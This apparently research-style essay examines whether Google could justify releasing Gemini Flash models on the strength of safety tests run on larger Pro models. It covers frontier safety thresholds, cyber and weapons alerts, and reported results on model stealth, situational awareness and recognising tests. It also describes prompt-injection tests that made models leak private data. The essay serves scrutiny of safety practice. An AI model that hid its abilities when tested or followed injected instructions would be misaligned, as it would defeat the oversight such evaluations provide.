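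The record for the next Gemini 4 models is less clear. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported on 28 October that Google was at first limiting Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders. Google made the model widely available on 10 November, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). It began offering Gemini 4 Neon to paying subscribers on 18 November, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis* (Levytam, 2026).

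On 23 November, Google's index listed neither Carbon nor Neon. This is weak evidence that they had no model cards, because the newest Gemini entry was from 5 November, before either model was widely available. Google may have published the cards elsewhere and not yet updated the index.

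## Can Flash rely on the safety tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the company good reason to think that Gemini 2.5 Flash lacked most of the dangerous abilities Google tests for. The reasoning is weaker for cyberattacks, because Pro had already reached an early warning threshold for them and Flash was almost as good as Pro at some kinds of programming. Google published the Pro results after it launched Flash, so nobody outside the company could check them on launch day.

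In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Flash, dated 26 June 2025, Google gave no frontier safety results for Flash. It wrote that it had tested 2.5 Pro Preview, which reached no critical capability level. Google argued that it could rely on those results because Flash was "less capable" than that model and therefore unlikely to reach a critical capability level either.

Google may have made the same argument in the first version of the card. The June paragraph still calls the larger model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", although that model was no longer in preview by then, so Google probably wrote the paragraph earlier. But it could have done so at any time in May, and news stories about the first version focused on content safety.

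### How the framework works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), dated 4 February, was in force when Google launched Flash. It covers four risks: that a model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; that it could help them carry out cyberattacks; that it could speed up AI research so much that others could build powerful models unsafely; and that it could deliberately undermine human control, which Google calls deceptive alignment.

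For each risk, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and defines critical capability levels by the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Google then tests a model, giving it the kind of supporting software that users would probably build around it, and compares the scores with an alert threshold set well below the critical level.

If the model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. If the model reaches the threshold, Google investigates how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan may call for stronger safeguards, more tests or a halt to deployment.

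The method depends on how far apart the rounds of testing are. In the first version of the framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind called for new tests after a sixfold increase in "effective compute" or three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines model size, data, computing power and better algorithms, and a sixfold increase corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. In the 2025 version, Google promised only to test "regularly" and whenever a model might show an exceptional increase in ability.

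The method also depends on abilities not jumping between rounds. Google DeepMind researchers call this the "approximate continuity" assumption in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They expect general abilities to improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time if those inputs grow quickly.

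Their evidence is better for broad averages than for single skills. One study they cite predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that went into that model. Scores on individual tasks are often harder to predict. But the researchers found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step, and in the two they describe, that step was about a tenfold increase in training compute. They also concede that outsiders might discover a better way of using a model after its release, which would give users abilities that nobody had tested.

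Continuity lets Google extend a result to slightly stronger models. For Flash, Google argues from a stronger model to a weaker one, which ought to be a safer inference. If Flash is worse than 2.5 Pro at everything that matters, it can't reach a capability level that 2.5 Pro didn't reach. The difficulty is showing that Flash is worse at all of those things.

The framework covers only "our most powerful frontier models", so it did not require Google to test Flash separately. Google put its effort into its strongest models. In May 2025, for example, Kavukcuoglu announced that the company was taking extra time for frontier safety tests of Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode for 2.5 Pro, because it was "defining the frontier".

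### What Google found in 2.5 Pro

The table shows the results for the March version of 2.5 Pro, from the model card that Google updated on 9 May 2025. The table combines some closely related levels.

| Risk | Critical capability level, in brief | Result | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Substantially increases a poorly resourced group's ability to cause mass casualties | Detailed technical knowledge, but no consistent help through the hardest stages | Not reached |
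| Cyber autonomy | Drastically cuts the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organisations | Solved 75 of 76 easy, 10 of 13 medium and 1 of 13 hard challenges | Not reached |
| Cyber uplift | Helps attackers enough to cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold | Solved 6 of 8 easy, 11 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard challenges | Reached |
| AI research | Automates AI research at a competitive cost, or substantially speeds up AI progress | Averaged 0.73, where 1 is a good human-written solution | Not reached |
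| Undermining human control | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule this out | Solved 2 of 5 stealth and 2 of 11 awareness challenges | Not reached |

Some of these results are less firm than others. Google had no dedicated test of whether 2.5 Pro could speed up AI research. It inferred that the model probably could not, based on its results on a set of research engineering tasks. In the card's text, Google puts the model at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance on those tasks, which seems inconsistent with an average of 0.73. Google had recalculated the average by another method and seems not to have updated the text.

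The cyber uplift result matters most for Flash. Google rates the easy challenges at the level of a college student and the hard ones at the level of an experienced security professional. It concluded that 2.5 Pro still lacked some skills needed in real operations, but thought a revised model might reach the critical level "in the next few months". It promised to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

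Google kept at least part of that promise. When it released a new version of 2.5 Pro in May, it repeated some of the cyber tests and relied on the March results for the other risks. The May version solved 5 easy, 13 medium and 4 hard challenges, about the same as before. The technical report on the 2.5 family raised the figures for 2.5 Pro to 7 easy, 14 medium and 6 hard. The model had still not reached the critical level, but it now solved half of the hard challenges.

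### When the results became public

Google almost certainly first published these results on 28 April 2025, 34 days after it released 2.5 Pro and 11 days after it released Flash. The 2.5 Pro card of 16 April included none of them, and the 9 May version corrected an earlier set, so the first set must have come out between those dates. On 28 April, Google added a mention of outside testers, which appears in the frontier safety section of the May version.

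On 17 April, the public had no frontier safety results for either model. Dataconomy reported the next day that Thomas Woodside hoped the promised report on Flash meant Google would publish more often, including tests of models it had not yet released. Google instead published results for 2.5 Pro, which had been public for more than a month, and later applied them to Flash.

Google may already have had the Pro results privately by then. In the May card, however, it instead cited tests of Gemini 2.0, which it said had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. That prediction was right for 2.5 Pro, but 2.5 Pro did reach the cyber alert threshold, so one safety margin was already gone by the time Google applied the reasoning to Flash.

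### Was Flash really less capable?

Gemini 2.5 Pro was stronger than Flash on general benchmarks, but its lead varied widely. The table compares the June version of Flash with the May version of 2.5 Pro. Results from different model cards are not strictly comparable, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

| Benchmark | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 82.8% | 83.0% |
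| Questions about images (MMMU) | 79.7% | 79.6% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 60.4% | 63.2% |
| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | 63.9% | 75.6% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 72.0% | 83.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 17.8% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 26.9% | 50.8% |

General benchmarks are reasonable evidence about dangerous abilities, because a model that is better at many ordinary tasks is usually better at related harmful ones. But they can't show that the model that is better overall is better at every skill. The continuity paper acknowledges that single tasks are less predictable than averages. A small model with extra training in one field could outperform a larger one in that field and still be worse overall.

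For weapons, the comparison mostly supports Google. Helping with a weapon requires detailed, accurate knowledge, and Flash answered just over half as many factual questions correctly as 2.5 Pro. The two models scored equally on science questions, which is a reason for some caution. But 2.5 Pro had stayed below the alert threshold, so Google still had a margin if Flash turned out slightly more capable than expected.

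Google had no such margin for cyber uplift. Flash scored less than three points below 2.5 Pro on fixing software, which requires a model to read unfamiliar code, use tools and correct its own mistakes over many steps. Those skills are also useful in cyberattacks. Flash was much weaker at other coding tests, so it was probably weaker at the cyber challenges too, but Google could have found out by running them on Flash, as it did with the May version of 2.5 Pro. Google did have more reason to test that version, because it was better at code than its predecessor, while Flash was worse than 2.5 Pro.

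Flash's lower price further complicates the comparison. Google counts a cyber challenge as solved if a model succeeds in at least one of 10 to 50 attempts, and someone with a fixed budget can make more attempts with a cheaper model. Google also defines both cyber levels partly by how much a model reduces the cost of an attack. More attempts would not help with a task Flash cannot do at all, and in a real attack failed attempts might alert the victim. But the two models' results could be closer if they were compared at equal cost instead of with equal numbers of attempts.

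The Pro tests also provide little evidence about which requests Flash would agree to. Critical capability levels are based on what a model could do without safeguards, so refusing fewer requests does not bring a model closer to reaching one. A model that refuses less may still be easier to misuse below those levels, and Flash broke Google's content rules more often than its predecessor.

Google's technical report has an example of how safety can vary independently of general ability. Google tested whether hidden instructions could make Flash and 2.5 Pro leak private information, using three methods to generate the instructions. The best instructions from each method succeeded against Flash in 4%, 41% and 54% of scenarios, and against 2.5 Pro in 64%, 61% and 31%. Flash resisted the first two methods better than 2.5 Pro did, and the third worse. These tests measure a weakness rather than a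 dangerous ability, but nobody could have predicted the results from the models' benchmark scores.

### Did Google test Flash separately?

Google's technical report gives conclusions about the critical capability levels only for 2.5 Pro. But in discussing the cyber results, Google refers to "Gemini 2.5 models" and adds that "no model" reached the critical level in its extra tests, so it may have run some of those tests on Flash. The Flash card it updated that month does not mention any such tests.

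Google stated in the report that it had "not carried out external safety testing on the Flash models", because it reserves that programme for its most capable models with the largest gains. The outside groups tested the May preview of 2.5 Pro, not the final release, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and whether the model would pursue hidden goals. Relying on the 2.5 Pro tests therefore meant having neither an independent check on Flash nor Google's own tests of it.

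The day Flash launched, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported a related worry from Kevin Bankston. Because Google planned only one full report per model family, he feared that it might stop publishing separate results for versions tailored to coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the model they come from. Flash is a separate, smaller model rather than a tailored version of 2.5 Pro, but readers also have to judge it from tests of a model that may differ in important ways.

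### What happened when Flash models overtook Pro

Google continued to use the argument, with little change at first. Its December 2025 *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* again described the smaller model as "less capable" and relied on Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

After the launch, Google wrote clearer rules on when to test again. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) requires a new risk assessment for a later version of a frontier model if it has "meaningful new capabilities" or a material increase in performance. Version 3.1 (April 2026) requires one only if Google also believes that the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Google judges this partly from general benchmarks, and may run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests. It may do the same for models that are not at the frontier, but does not promise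 to.

These rules leave much to Google's discretion. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the update improved the framework overall, but that the framework still relied on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

In May 2026, Google could no longer simply call Flash the weaker model. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), shows Flash ahead of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding and agent benchmarks. Flash scored 76.2% to 3.1 Pro's 70.3% on computer terminal tasks, and 57.9% to 43.0% on financial analysis. It trailed 3.1 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam and abstract puzzles.

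Google still relied on 3.1 Pro, which it called its "most generally capable" model, but now argued that Flash had no material increase in performance "with respect to Frontier Safety". Earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the cyber alert threshold, so Google ran additional cyber tests on Flash and found it below the critical level. This addressed the main weakness of the 2025 argument, though the card gives no scores.

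Two months later, it was harder to argue that Flash could rely on Pro's tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports that the new model beats 3.1 Pro on every performance benchmark listed. Flash scored 49% on long software engineering tasks, against 12% for Pro, and 63.9% on machine learning engineering, against 42.6%. Google again reported extra tests only for cyber. Machine learning engineering is closely related to AI research, so Flash's 21-point lead there seems a good reason to run the research tests on it too. The lead does not imply that Flash was near the critical level for AI research risk, because engineering tasks are a small part of that research.

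Google ran the full set of safety tests on the next model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026), it reached no critical level and none of the lower "tracked" levels that Google had introduced in April, but it reached the alert thresholds for cyber uplift and weapons. Google also found it better than 3.1 Pro at recognising its situation, including when it was being tested. On that measure at least, 3.1 Pro's results would have understated Flash's ability.

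The weapons alert is especially relevant to the earlier argument because the cards for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash mention an alert only for cyber. The new model may have triggered it by being more capable, since it scored 82.1% on a set of biology research tasks, up from 76.1% for 3.6 Flash. But 3.6 Flash may already have reached the weapons threshold without Google noticing, since its card reports no new weapons tests.

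In *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, Shao (2026) reported in September that Gemini 3.5 Pro, due in June, had still not appeared and that 3.8 Flash was Google's best-performing model on a closely watched index. By then Google had no stronger released model whose tests could set an upper limit for Flash, so it had little choice but to test a Flash model directly.

For 3.8 Flash, Google relied on the tests of 3.7 Flash, released three weeks earlier. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) states that the new model had no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance in the areas the framework covers. Two models released so close together are probably alike, and Google had tested 3.7 Flash thoroughly. But 3.8 Flash was the stronger model, so Google needed the continuity assumption again. 3.7 Flash had also already reached the alert thresholds for weapons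 and cyber. Google had run extra cyber tests on 3.5 and 3.6 Flash for that reason, but the card for 3.8 Flash reports no additional tests for weapons or cyber.
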